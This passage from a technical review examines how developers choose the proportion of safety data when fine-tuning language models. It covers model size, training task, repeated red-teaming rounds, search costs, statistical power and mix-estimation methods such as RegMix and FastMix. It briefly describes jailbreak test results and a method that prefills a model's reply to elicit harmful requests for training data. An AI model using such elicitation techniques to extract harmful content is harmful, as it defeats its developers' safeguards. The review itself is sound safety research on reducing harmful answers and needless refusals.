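The best proportion also depends on the model's size. In 2024, while developing Llama 3, Meta found that its models with 8 billion weights needed a larger proportion of safety data than its models with 70 billion to be comparably safe. The larger models were better at telling harmful requests from borderline ones, so they struck a better balance between harmful answers and false refusals. Meta used different safety mixes for different sizes.

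A developer who tunes the mix on a small model to save money may choose the wrong proportion for a large one, and the direction of the error depends on the rule for choosing the mix. Suppose the developer raises the share of safety data for an 8B model until the model reaches a target attack success rate. A 70B model would need less safety data to reach the same target, so copying the share would probably cause needless refusals. If the developer instead stops when the 8B model refuses 10% of harmless requests, that model may reach the limit early because it confuses harmful and harmless requests more often. The 70B model would then get less safety data than it could handle.

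In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence on size, although they mainly study the effect of earlier training. They start with Qwen3 base models, which have only been pretrained. Before SFT, they add a stage in which the model trains on documents and reasoning it generated itself from about 185,000 harmful and ordinary prompts. The documents for both kinds of prompt follow the same outline, which includes the user's goal, the relevant knowledge and the possible consequences of an answer.

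They then fine-tuned each model on about 10,000 examples with a safety share of 0%, 50% or 100%. These are the average attack success rates:

| Model | Extra safety stage | 0% safety | 50% safety | 100% safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | No | 26.3 | 17.2 | 18.7 |
| | Yes | 11.2 | 8.9 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | No | 13.6 | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| | Yes | 7.6 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | No | 11.6 | 12.6 | 9.2 |
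| | Yes | 5.1 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

Without the extra stage, raising the share of safety data from zero to 50% made the smallest model much safer but had no effect on the largest, which fits Meta's finding. However, this pattern depends on which model wrote the training responses. Each model wrote its own in these runs. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them, the same change cut the 8B model's rate from 20.4% to 10.5%.

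Earlier training has a clearer effect. After the extra stage, the 1.7B model was safer with no safety data in SFT (11.2%) than the ordinary version with 50% safety data (17.2%). A developer who reused the 50% share on the model with the extra stage would improve its safety by only 2.3 points.

A developer still has to choose the share of safety data in the extra stage. On Qwen3 4B, Zhao and colleagues varied the share of harmful prompts in this stage while keeping the total amount of data fixed. With harmful prompts alone, attack success fell to zero, but over-refusal rose sharply and general ability dropped. They judged that 25% gave the best overall balance. Testing each candidate share means repeating the stage, which uses about 200 million tokens.

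The same dataset can even help one model and harm another, depending on how safe each model already is. Using a 10% share of Aegis, Fang and colleagues lowered the average rate of unsafe answers for Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral but raised it for OLMo 2, from 0.95% to 2.53%. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, already refused almost every harmful request in the tests, and the Aegis replies may have been less cautious than its own.

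### The training task

When a developer trains a safe model for a new task, the right amount of safety data for keeping it safe also depends on the task. The table below shows some of the individual results behind the Aegis averages from Zhang and colleagues. Each cell gives the attack success rate after training without safety data, followed by the rate after training with a 1% share of random Aegis examples.

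| Task | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolving pronouns (WinoGrande) | 16.47 → 1.75 | 21.09 → 8.31 | 77.12 → 15.73 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 30.96 → 5.37 | 15.63 → 13.46 | 90.27 → 27.85 |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 14.87 → 3.28 | 17.51 → 27.07 | 74.55 → 31.93 |
| Writing code (Magicoder) | 28.48 → 21.75 | 20.67 → 3.19 | 81.92 → 80.71 |
| Translation (DocBlocks) | 13.96 → 12.03 | 16.89 → 16.99 | 67.53 → 66.67 |

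Including one per cent safety data made Mistral far safer after pronoun training, but did almost nothing after training on code or translation. Answer length may be part of the reason. WinoGrande, the pronoun task, is multiple-choice with very short answers, so a few refusals can make up a large part of the text that the model learns to write. DocBlocks has whole paragraphs of translation, so the same refusals make up very little of the text. Length doesn't explain everything, since Qwen2.5 became much safer with code and less safe with medical questions.

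*GR-SAP* tests the share itself more directly. Its starting point is that developers rarely publish the safety data behind a model, so Fang and colleagues have the model generate a substitute:

1. They tell the model that it refused a request on some subject, such as theft or self-harm, and ask it to repeat the request. They also write the first words of its reply, so that it continues with a request of its own invention. They do this 512 times for each of 38 subjects.
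2. They discard near-duplicates, off-topic requests and those with unusually predictable or unpredictable wording.
3. The model answers the remaining requests, and WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, flags the unsafe answers.
4. For each flagged answer, the researchers tell the model that the request is harmful and ask it to refuse. The refusal replaces the unsafe answer.

Generating and cleaning the data takes about 13 minutes on one H100 GPU. Fang and colleagues call the requests that initially drew an unsafe answer "difficult" and the rest "easy". They fix the total at $N$ examples and use $rN$ of these safety examples and $(1-r)N$ task examples, where $r$ is the safety share. Half the safety examples are difficult, as long as there are enough of them.

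Experiments with OLMo 2 and Llama 3 varied the share of safety data, $r$, from 0 to 0.3. They measured the harmful score, which is the attack success rate as judged by WildGuard. Raising $r$ from 0 to 0.1 lowered OLMo 2's harmful score on WildJailbreak from 2.94% to 1.67% with GSM8K training and from 3.02% to 1.38% with MATH training. The same change lowered Llama 3's score far more, from 22.88% to 0.86% with GSM8K training.

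Raising the share towards 0.3 then made Llama 3 less safe. Its harmful score rose from 0.86% to 8.07% after GSM8K training and from 0.62% to 4.54% after MATH training. Even 8.07% was below the 10.50% the model scored before any of this training, so the extra data undid only part of the gain. Fang and colleagues saw a similar U-shape in most of their tests.

They suggest that a large amount of added data introduces noise and makes the model less able to distinguish what to refuse. That is possible, but their theory doesn't predict it. Their bound on the loss of safety has a term proportional to $(1-r)/r$, which falls from 9 to about 2.3 as the share $r$ rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and its other terms don't depend on $r$. The bound therefore tightens as the share rises, although the actual loss could still grow within it.

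Another possible explanation is a shortage of difficult examples. GSM8K training used 7,168 examples in total, so splitting the safety data evenly between difficult and easy examples required about 360 difficult ones at a safety share of 0.1 and about 1,075 at 0.3. The method generates 19,456 requests before filtering, and typically fewer than 10% draw an unsafe answer. If filtering removed half of the requests, fewer than 1,000 difficult examples would remain, and easy ones would have to make up the shortfall at 0.3.

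That matters because about three quarters of Llama 3's improvement came from the difficult examples. At a share of 0.1, its harmful score averaged 0.58% with them and 4.99% without them, compared with 6.28% with no safety data at all. But a shortage of difficult examples alone would more likely make the improvement level off, since the model would still see at least as many of them at 0.3 as at 0.1. Safety would get worse only if the easy examples did some harm. They might, because a safe answer isn't always a refusal, and some easy examples may teach the model to help with requests that sound harmful. Raising the share while keeping the ratio of difficult to easy examples fixed would test this.

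There is also some evidence that a share can carry over. A share of 0.1 lowered the average harmful score for all four models on all five tasks that Fang and colleagues tried, and it usually reduced task accuracy by less than one point. A developer using this method could reasonably start with 0.1. But they varied the share on only two of the models, so 0.1 may not be the best choice for Qwen2.5 or Mistral, whose harmful scores still averaged 10.70% and 13.68%.

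The ranking of safety datasets is less stable. In Fang and colleagues' runs, Llama 3 was safer with its own generated data than with Aegis. Zhang and colleagues used a 1% share, LoRA and a learning rate 100 times higher. In their runs, Llama 3 had a higher attack success rate with random examples from the generated data (11.99%) than with Aegis (7.50%).

### Each new round of testing

Adversarial testing changes the mix even when the model and the task stay the same. Suppose a developer has settled on 4,000 safety examples and 12,000 general ones, a safety share of 25%. Testers then find new attacks, and the developer adds 1,000 refusals in each of three rounds. The share rises to 37%, and restoring it to 25% would take another 9,000 general examples. Even then, 25% may no longer be the best share, because the model may already refuse the earlier attacks and the best weights can shift as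 the dataset grows.

Menezes and colleagues found that Manacá's over-refusal rose sharply when they increased the number of harmful requests from 50 to 465 without adding general data.

Mou and colleagues argue that repeated rebalancing leads to a cumulative loss of general ability, but their experiment supports this only in part. They divided 15 kinds of jailbreak into three groups and added one group per round, using full-parameter DPO on safety data alone. Llama 3.1's MMLU score fell from 54.48 to 53.26 after the first round, 52.87 after the second and 44.65 after the third. Qwen2.5's fell only from 70.43 to 69.75 over the three rounds. Some models can therefore lose general ability sharply after several rounds when a developer adds no general data. The researchers did not run the same rounds with a rebalanced mix, so they did not measure how much ability it would preserve or how much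 searching it would take. Instead, they compared DPO with LoRA on safety data alone, which needs no mix.

### How developers report their choices

*State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025), on the coding model Mify-Coder, describes experiments with different proportions of harmful and general examples, plus examples of secure code. The developers adjusted the proportion of safety data throughout training because they wanted the model to detect harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Their account of this process gives no figure for the proportion, and a single figure would not describe a mix that kept changing.

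Menezes and colleagues used trial and error to arrive at a final mix of 44% safety data for Manacá. On a larger test than the ones they had used to tune it, the model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. The mix worked for this model, but when they later compared proportions, they trained only one model at each, and they don't know whether the same pattern would appear at another size.

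## What a search costs

A developer who can't copy a proportion from someone else has to pay for a search. With a small model and two kinds of data, the training can cost less than $100. The price rises steeply with larger models, more kinds of data and repeated rounds of adversarial testing.

The whole search costs

$$C = R \times M \times S \times (T + G + J)$$

Here $M$ is the number of mixes, and $S$ is the number of training runs per mix, each with a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the examples. $T$, $G$ and $J$ are the costs of training one model, generating its test answers and judging them. $R$ is the number of rounds of adversarial testing that require a new search. $M$, $S$ and $R$ multiply, so a developer who tries 11 mixes with three seeds in each of four rounds trains and tests 132 models.

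### How the number of mixes grows

With two sources of data and steps of 10%, the safety share can be 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, which makes 11 mixes. In general, a developer who divides the mix into $m$ equal portions and shares them among $k$ sources has

$$M = \binom{m+k-1}{k-1}$$

possibilities. This is the number of ways to lay $m$ portions in a row and place $k-1$ dividers among them.

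| Sources | Mixes in steps of 10% | Mixes in steps of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 21 |
| 3 | 66 | 231 |
| 4 | 286 | 1,771 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 10,626 |

Developers often have more than two sources of data. Refusals, borderline requests and general data make three, and splitting the general data into conversation, mathematics and code makes five. Varying the shares of five sources in steps of 10% gives 1,001 possible mixes. Many are obviously poor, such as those with no refusals, but 126 remain even if every source must supply at least 10% of the data. These counts assume a fixed dataset size, and trying three sizes would triple them.

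### A worked example

Li and colleagues searched in two stages for the composition of LIS, their dataset of 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 borderline ones. They first trained an 8B Llama 3.1 model on safety data alone, trying seven amounts from 600 to 1,800 examples. The share of unsafe answers fell from 2.75% with 600 examples to 1.00% with 1,000, then only to 0.70% with 1,800. They then combined each of three middle amounts (1,000, 1,200 and 1,400) with five amounts of borderline data, from 600 to 1,400 examples. This produced 15 mixes, in which safety data made up 42% to 70% of the examples.

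Training on the final dataset took 0.99 GPU-hours, or about seven minutes on eight Nvidia H20 GPUs. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour. Li and colleagues also estimated the GPU-hours needed to train on two larger safety datasets using each dataset's original recipe. TRIDENT-Core, which has 26,000 examples, would take 11.5 GPU-hours, and WildJailbreak, which has 262,000, would take 289.2.

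For example, 15 runs of each recipe would take about 15, 173 and 4,338 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price that *Olmo 3* (2025) uses for Nvidia's H100, they would cost about $30, $345 and $8,700. These figures don't show how the cost depends on the safety data alone, because the recipes differ in other ways too. TRIDENT's uses LoRA and goes through the data seven times, while WildJailbreak's adds a large general instruction dataset.

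Before comparing mixes, Li and colleagues trained 108 models to choose a learning rate, a batch size and the number of passes through the data. They trained these models with 1,200 safety examples, then used the same best combination for all 15 mixes. The best combination may well change with the mix, but tuning each mix separately would have taken 1,620 runs.

### The cost of testing

Testing can take as long as training. Zhao and colleagues took about an hour and a half on four GPUs to fine-tune Qwen3 4B and another one to two hours to test it. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), a study of code-writing models, reports roughly 640 H100-hours of training and about 500 of testing, including failed and discarded runs. For *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), one set of supervised fine-tuning runs cost about $48 on a commercial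 training service. The tests for lost ability took about 30 hours on an H100, which would cost about $60 at $2 an hour.

The full set of tests that Mou and colleagues used requires more than 30,000 answers from each fine-tuned model, including 20 attempts at each programming task. Llama Guard 2 then has to judge about half of the answers for safety. Testing five mixes on each of two models takes more than 300,000 answers.

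Testing on fewer prompts takes less compute, but it makes the mixes hard to tell apart. Menezes and colleagues compared their six mixes on 16 harmful requests, so their scores of 93.8% and 87.5% differ by only one refusal, 15 versus 14.

A Wilson interval shows how much a score like this could owe to the choice of prompts. If a model refuses a share $\hat p$ of $n$ prompts, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

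with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 15 refusals out of 16, it runs from about 72% to 99%, and for 14 it runs from 64% to 97%. Even a perfect 16 out of 16 is compatible with a true rate as low as 81%. The two mixes could easily be equally safe, or the one with the lower score could be safer. On the later test with 218 harmful requests, the final model's refusal rate has a much narrower interval, from 94.1% to 98.7%.

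How many prompts would it take to separate two mixes that differ by five points? A standard formula gives the number for each mix:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For true refusal rates of 90% and 95%, $n$ is about 430. Distinguishing over-refusal rates of 5% and 10% takes the same number of harmless prompts. Differences between rates near 50% are harder to detect, so separating 50% from 55% takes about 1,560 prompts.

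Giving every model the same prompts reduces the number needed, because the developer can compare two models using only the prompts on which they differ. Suppose the first model alone refuses 6% of all prompts and the second alone refuses 1%. A paired test would then need only about 220 prompts to detect the five-point difference in refusal rates.

More prompts don't remove the variation between training runs. If the refusal rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between the averages of two equally good mixes has a standard deviation of

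$$\sigma\sqrt{2/S}$$

If the standard deviation across seeds, $\sigma$, is two points and each mix is trained with one seed, the difference between two mixes' scores has a standard error of 2.8 points, so a five-point gap could still be due to chance. Using four seeds per mix reduces the standard error to 1.4 points but quadruples the cost.

Comparing many mixes on one test also makes the top-scoring mix look safer than it is. If 15 mixes all had a true refusal rate of 95%, the best of them would score nearly 97% on a 430-prompt test by chance. A developer therefore needs new prompts to measure how safe the chosen mix is.

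Errors in judging replies can be as large as the differences between mixes. Menezes and colleagues used a phrase search that counted six of the 218 harmful requests as not refused. They then read the six replies and found that four were refusals in unexpected wording and only one was a real safety failure.

Zhang and colleagues report that annotators who checked the automatic judge for *FalseReject* by hand took an average of 73 seconds per answer. At that speed, one person would need about 260 hours to judge the answers for 15 mixes, each tested on 430 harmful and 430 harmless prompts.

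A developer doesn't have to determine which of several almost equally good mixes is best. Li and colleagues tested each mix on 2,000 harmful prompts and 500 borderline ones. The mix with 1,200 examples of each type gave 22 unsafe answers and seven needless refusals, and the mix with 1,400 of each gave 21 and eight. If those were the true unsafe rates, telling them apart reliably would take about 670,000 harmful prompts per mix. The researchers preferred the smaller dataset, which was sensible because the extra 400 examples had no measurable benefit.

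### How developers economize

The most common way to shorten a search is to test only a few widely spaced proportions of safety data. Mou and colleagues tried five, and Zhao and colleagues tried only three. Testing three is enough to show whether safety data helps, but the best proportion could be anywhere between them. A developer can start with a few widely spaced proportions and then test more only around the best one, as Li and colleagues did with the amount of safety data. This works if the results change smoothly, but it can miss a second range of good proportions.

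Another way to save compute is to repeat only the most promising run. For the 32B model in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers tried five learning rates for supervised fine-tuning and ran a second seed only for the best. This took six runs instead of the ten needed to repeat every setting, but with this approach a good setting that does poorly by chance on its first run is never retested.

Developers also reduce testing. Zhao and colleagues used at most 300 prompts from each benchmark. With 300 prompts, the chance of detecting the difference between 90% and 95% falls from 80% to about 65%, although averaging over several benchmarks, as they did, partly offsets this. Li and colleagues measured over-refusal for only 60 of the models in their 108-run search, and they looked for stock refusal phrases instead of using a language model to judge the responses.

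Copying a ratio from earlier work avoids the search. For *FalseReject*, Zhang and colleagues took a 90:10 split between general and safety data from *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, in which a different team (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) trained models to abandon an unsafe answer partway through and start again. That team used 12,260 general examples and 1,367 safety examples. The only other mix they mention is an even split, which hardly improved safety in preliminary experiments and made the model much less helpful. That is a good reason to prefer 10% safety data to 50%, but it doesn't show that 10% is better than 5% or 20%.

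The copied ratio also had to work with different data, since the backtracking study contrasted safe and unsafe replies and the *FalseReject* prompts are all harmless. Even so, adding the *FalseReject* examples to general data raised the share of harmless test prompts that Llama 3 8B answered at least partly from 57% to 99%, with no loss on MMLU. A copied ratio can evidently work well enough, but a developer who hasn't tried other mixes can't know how much better another one would be.

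Reusing a mix is safer when most of the data stays the same. For *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a 7B model with a new architecture, the developers started with the fine-tuning data for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 and tripled the tool-use data. This increased the total from 45.4 to 47.6 billion tokens, so about 95% of the new mix came from the old one.

### Is the search expensive?

Mou and colleagues describe the search for the best proportion as computationally expensive, but they give no GPU-hours, running times or prices in the main text or the appendices. They report using eight H20 GPUs, the same kind and number as Li and colleagues, which makes a rough estimate possible.

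A run on LIS goes through 2,400 examples twice, so it processes 4,800 examples in 0.99 GPU-hours. The five mixes that Mou and colleagues compared contain 80,000 examples in total, and training went through each mix three times, so it processed 240,000. At the same speed, the sweep would take about 50 GPU-hours per model, or a little over six hours on their machine. Their jailbreak prompts are probably longer than the requests in LIS, so it could take two or three times as long. At $2 per GPU-hour, even 150 GPU-hours would cost only $300.

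The proposed alternative, training with LoRA on the 4,000 safety examples alone, processes a twentieth as many examples as the sweep, but at this scale that saves only perhaps $100 to $300 per model in training costs.

Other small projects have similar budgets. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which compares LoRA with full fine-tuning for models that classify prompts as safe or unsafe, used 109 GPU-hours and cost $88.60 in total. Training for the main experiment took 45 of those hours. Pilots, data generation and follow-up experiments took most of the rest, so a budget that covers only the planned runs can easily be half of what the project needs. Testing can also take little compute. For *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), it took less than one GPU-hour per benchmark for models with 3 and 7 billion weights.

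A search over mixes would cost far more for a large model than for LIS. For the 32B reasoning model in *Olmo 3*, the developers tried four learning rates at once, using 256 GPUs for 36 hours on each. One run therefore took 9,216 GPU-hours, or about $18,000. The table multiplies the cost of one training run by the number of possible mixes when the proportions vary in steps of 10%. It leaves out testing, repeated seeds and later rounds, and the GPUs differ, so the costs are only roughly comparable.

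| Training run | GPU-hours per run | 2 sources (11 mixes) | 3 sources (66 mixes) | 5 sources (1,001 mixes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIS, 8B model | 0.99 | 11 | 65 | 991 |
| TRIDENT-Core recipe, 8B model | 11.5 | 127 | 759 | 11,512 |
| WildJailbreak recipe, 8B model | 289.2 | 3,181 | 19,087 | 289,489 |
| *Olmo 3*, 32B model | 9,216 | 101,376 | 608,256 | 9,225,216 |

At $2 per GPU-hour, the searches in the last row would cost about $200,000 for two sources, $1.2 million for three and $18 million for five. The entire training of the 32B model took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, or 1.4 million GPU-hours. Searching three sources would add 44% to that, and searching five would take nearly seven times as much computing as training the model did.

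Fine-tuning on the Olmo 3 training answers takes an unusually large amount of computing because they contain long reasoning. For the older OLMo 2 models, *mSFT* (2026) estimates that everything after pretraining used 0.3% to 0.5% of the total computing, and that supervised fine-tuning used about 3% of that share. One fine-tuning run therefore used only 0.01% to 0.02% of the total, and a search over 66 mixes would have added about 1%. A company that had just paid for pretraining could easily afford that, but for a developer who downloads a finished model, the same search might take up most of the budget.

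Repeated rounds add the most cost when each run is already expensive. The 132 runs in the earlier example (11 mixes, three seeds and four rounds) would take about 131 GPU-hours with LIS, or roughly $260. With the WildJailbreak recipe, they would take 38,000 GPU-hours and cost about $76,000. With the 32B model, they would cost about $2.4 million, close to the $2.8 million cost of the model's original training.

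## Estimating the best mix with fewer training runs

Searching for the best mix takes a lot of compute because each candidate needs its own training run. Several methods are meant to find a good mix with fewer or smaller runs. Some fit a curve to the results of small runs and use it to predict the loss for untried mixes. Others adjust the mix while a single model trains. Researchers developed most of these methods for pretraining, and nearly all are designed to find the mix with the lowest loss, which may not be the safest mix or the one with the fewest needless refusals.

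### Fitting a curve to small runs

In RegMix, a pretraining method from 2024, the developer trains hundreds of very small proxy models on different mixes and measures each one's loss on the same validation text, which is kept out of training. The developer then fits a regression that predicts the loss from the mix. Evaluating the regression takes almost no computing, so the developer can use it to compare a huge number of mixes and train the real model only on the best. In *RegMix-D* (2026), which extends the method, each proxy trains on about 1 billion tokens using one GPU, and the real model trains on 25 billion using eight. CLIMB, from 2025, needs fewer proxies because it trains them in rounds and concentrates each round on the mixes that look most promising.

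The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the predicted best mix has to carry over from the mixes the developer tried to those they didn't, and from the proxies to the full-size model. Researchers disagree about the second step. RegMix's developers found that the ranking of mixes stayed stable across the sizes they tested, but Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, cite three studies in which mixes chosen on small models did not necessarily suit larger ones. There is also reason for doubt with safety data in particular, since Meta needed different safety mixes for its 8B and 70B models.

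Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by running the small experiments on the model they want to fine-tune, but with much less data. They predict the validation loss for each domain, or type of data, with the formula

$$L_i \approx C_i\,\big(N_i + k_i M_i^{\alpha_i}\big)^{-\beta_i} + E_i$$

- $N_i$ is the amount of training data from domain $i$, and $M_i$ is the amount from all the other domains together.
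- $k_i M_i^{\alpha_i}$ converts the other data into an equivalent amount of data from domain $i$. Because $\alpha_i$ is below 1, each extra token of other data helps less than the one before.
- $\beta_i$ sets how quickly more data lowers the loss, and $C_i$ sets the size of the effect.
- $E_i$ is the loss that would remain however much data the developer added.

For instruction-following data and Llama 3.2 3B, the fitted values were $k = 0.19$ and $\alpha = 0.53$. If one unit is 660,000 tokens, two units of mathematics and code would be equivalent to about 0.28 units of instruction data.

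The procedure for $K$ domains has four steps:

1. Train the model on an equal, small amount of data from every domain. In the main experiments this was 660,000 tokens from each.
2. Change the amount from one domain to a third, a half, twice and three times the original, keeping the others fixed, and train a model each time. Repeat this for every domain, which adds $4K$ runs to the first.
3. For each domain, find the values of $C$, $k$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $E$ that best fit its five measured losses.
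4. Add up the predicted losses for all the domains and find the mix that minimizes the total at the full data budget.

The last step uses sequential least squares programming, a standard numerical method that repeatedly approximates the total with a quadratic and moves towards the minimum. Li, Liu and Xing proved that the predicted total is convex, so any minimum the method finds is the lowest one.

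Estimating the best mix takes nine runs for two domains, 13 for three and 21 for five. A grid with steps of 10% has 11 mixes for two domains, so the saving is small, but it has 1,001 for five. Each run also uses much less data. The 13 datasets for three domains contain about 29 million tokens in total, while a grid of 21 mixes with 200 million tokens each contains 4.2 billion.

Li, Liu and Xing compared their method with this kind of grid, using instruction-following, mathematics and code data. They tested four models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, at token budgets of 5, 20 and 200 million. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

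Models trained on the fitted mix had perplexity that was on average 0.66% above the best in the grid. The detailed results show that this is the gap in perplexity over all three domains, although it appears in the abstract as a per-domain figure. Comparing perplexity in each domain with that of the best mix for that domain gives an average gap of about 1.9%. The 0.66% figure is the fairer test of the method because no single mix is likely to be best for every domain.

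The gap also grew with the token budget, from an average of about 0.3% at 5 million tokens to 1.1% at 200 million, which is still small given how many training runs the method avoids. Some growth is expected when a curve is fitted to small datasets and extended to larger ones.

Both the grid search and the formula gave different best weights at different budgets. Domains have different values of $\beta$, so their losses flatten at different rates as the amount of data grows. Data from other domains also becomes less useful relative to a domain's own data, since $\alpha$ is below 1. The best weights changed less as the budget increased, but a safety share that works with 5 million tokens may still be wrong for 200 million. A developer who has fitted the formula can recalculate the mix for a new budget without more training. Recalculating may not be enough after a round of adversarial testing,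 because safety examples based on new attacks could have different fitted values from the old ones.

### Can the formula represent harm?

The convexity proof requires $k$ to be positive, so under the formula, adding general data to a fixed amount of safety data always lowers the predicted safety loss. Mou and colleagues added general data in this way and found the opposite. A developer who relied on the formula in that situation would conclude that adding as much general data as possible was best for both goals.

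When the total amount of data is fixed, the formula does produce a trade-off, because each general example replaces a safety example. But it accounts only for the loss of the safety example, not for any damage the general one does. Allowing $k$ to be negative wouldn't easily fix this, because the total would no longer be guaranteed to be convex, and enough general data would make the bracket negative and its fractional power undefined.

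The fitting procedure also can't determine $k$ and $\alpha$ separately. All five runs used to fit a domain have the same amount of other data $M$, so $kM^{\alpha}$ is a single number that many pairs of $k$ and $\alpha$ can produce. The optimization then uses the formula with other values of $M$, where those pairs give different values of $kM^{\alpha}$.

The same training runs can provide the information needed to correct this. When the developer changes the amount of mathematics data, they can also measure the loss on code. Including these measurements in the fit would show whether data from one domain raises or lowers the loss on another, and by how much.

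The uncertainty about $\alpha$ is especially important when the developer cares about only one domain. To minimize that domain's loss with a total of $N$ tokens, the formula has to maximize $(N - M) + kM^{\alpha}$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$M^* = (k\alpha)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

provided this is less than $N$. It is always above zero, so the formula always includes some data from elsewhere, whether or not that data is useful. Li, Liu and Xing applied the method to a medical chatbot with only medical questions in the validation set. The calculated mix was 67.7% general data and 32.3% medical data. It slightly outperformed medical data alone, with a perplexity of 5.42 against 5.48 and an accuracy of 76.8% against 76.4%. General data may really help with medical questions, but the same formula would recommend some general data for refusals even if it weakened them.

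The predicted loss also never rises as a domain's own data increases with $M$ held constant. The formula therefore cannot represent cases where more safety data reduces safety, as Zhang and colleagues found with BeaverTails.

Other formulas allow one domain to harm another. The Data Mixing Law, which Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, compare with several alternatives, uses

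$$L_i \approx c_i + \kappa_i \exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij}h_j\Big)$$

where $h_j$ is the share of data from source $j$. A positive $t_{ij}$ means that more data from source $j$ raises the loss on domain $i$. With a safety share $s$ and one source of general data, the exponential for the safety loss becomes

$$\exp\big(t_s s + t_g(1-s)\big) = e^{t_g}\exp\big((t_s-t_g)s\big)$$

This curve either only rises or only falls as $s$ increases. Its shape depends only on the difference between the two coefficients, so a developer can't tell from it whether general data weakens refusals or merely displaces safety data. Separating the two effects would also require varying the total amount of data.

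More flexible curves could fit a loss that falls and then rises. According to *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, existing methods include quadratic functions and Gaussian processes, which estimate a smooth curve and its uncertainty. RegMix can use decision trees instead of a straight line. These methods assume less about the relationship between the mix and the loss, but they generally need more training runs to fit it reliably.

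Dai and Zheng attribute interactions between domains partly to competition for a model's limited capacity. In their account, domains share basic skills but have different specialized ones, and training on more data from one domain makes the model devote more capacity to that domain's skills. This may explain some of the interference between safety and general data, but probably not all of it, because general data also trains the model to comply with requests. A larger model should have less trouble fitting both sets of skills, but it would still need to learn when to refuse.

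### Learning the mix during one run

*FastMix* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the many small runs with one. It treats the choice of mix as a bilevel optimization problem, which is one optimization inside another. The inner problem is to train a model on a given mix, and the outer problem is to choose the mix that gives the trained model the lowest validation loss.

A developer normally controls the mix by drawing more examples from some sources than from others. Tan and colleagues draw equally from every source and multiply each source's loss by a weight. If $\alpha_i$ is the weight for source $i$ (unrelated to the $\alpha$ in the previous formula), the training loss is

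$$L_{\text{train}} = \sum_i \alpha_i L_i$$

This is also the average loss when the developer draws examples from source $i$ with probability $\alpha_i$. The weight therefore has the same average effect as the proportion, but the developer can change the weight gradually during training and calculate the effect.

Suppose one training step has learning rate $\eta$ and moves the model's parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'$:

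$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\sum_i \alpha_i \nabla L_i(\theta)$$

Increasing $\alpha_i$ slightly would move $\theta'$ further along the gradient from that source:

$$\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \alpha_i} = -\eta\nabla L_i(\theta)$$

The chain rule then gives the effect on the validation loss:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}(\theta')}{\partial \alpha_i} = -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta')\cdot\nabla L_i(\theta)$$

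When the dot product is positive, giving the source more weight lowers the validation loss, so FastMix raises $\alpha_i$. When it is negative, FastMix lowers $\alpha_i$. The weights must add up to 1, so each source's final weight depends on how it compares with the others.

A small example shows how this works for safety. Suppose a model has only two parameters, the safety gradient is $(1, -0.5)$ and the general gradient is $(-0.2, 1)$. To keep the example simple, assume that the validation examples have the same gradients as the training examples of the same kind. If the developer gives safety and general ability equal importance in validation, the validation gradient is halfway between the two, at $(0.4, 0.25)$. Its dot products are

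- safety: $0.4\times1 + 0.25\times(-0.5) = 0.275$
- general: $0.4\times(-0.2) + 0.25\times1 = 0.17$

Safety data has the larger dot product, so its share rises. If safety instead counts for 10% of the validation loss, the validation gradient is $(-0.08, 0.85)$. The dot products become −0.505 for safety and 0.866 for general data, so the safety share falls.

If the shares start equal, the combined step size is 0.1 and the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, the safety share would rise to 50.5% in the first case and fall to 43.4% in the second, even though the model and training data are the same. The two dot products are equal when safety counts for about 47% of the validation loss, so whether the safety share rises or falls depends on which side of that figure the developer chooses.

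With FastMix, developers therefore don't choose the share of safety data directly, but they still have to choose how much safety counts in validation. Both choices require weighing harmful answers against needless refusals and lost ability. Choosing the validation weights may be easier because it concerns the results a developer wants instead of the data that produces them. However, the weights apply to losses, and a developer can't readily tell how many harmful answers correspond to a given change in loss.

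The method saves a lot of computing. Tan and colleagues tested it in pretraining and in SFT, where they combined eight sources of data, including mathematics, code, dialogue and science. They searched for the best mix with a 1.5B model, then fine-tuned a 7B mathematics model on the mix they found. The scores are averages over 14 benchmarks for pretraining and four for SFT.

| Method | Pretraining: proxy runs | GPU-hours | Score | SFT: proxy runs | GPU-hours | Score |
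|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastMix | 1 | 1.3 | 48.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 65.4 |
| CLIMB | 64 | 71.9 | 47.5 | 64 | 117.4 | 59.9 |
| RegMix | 512 | 720.5 | 47.2 | 64 | 115.9 | below 59.9 |

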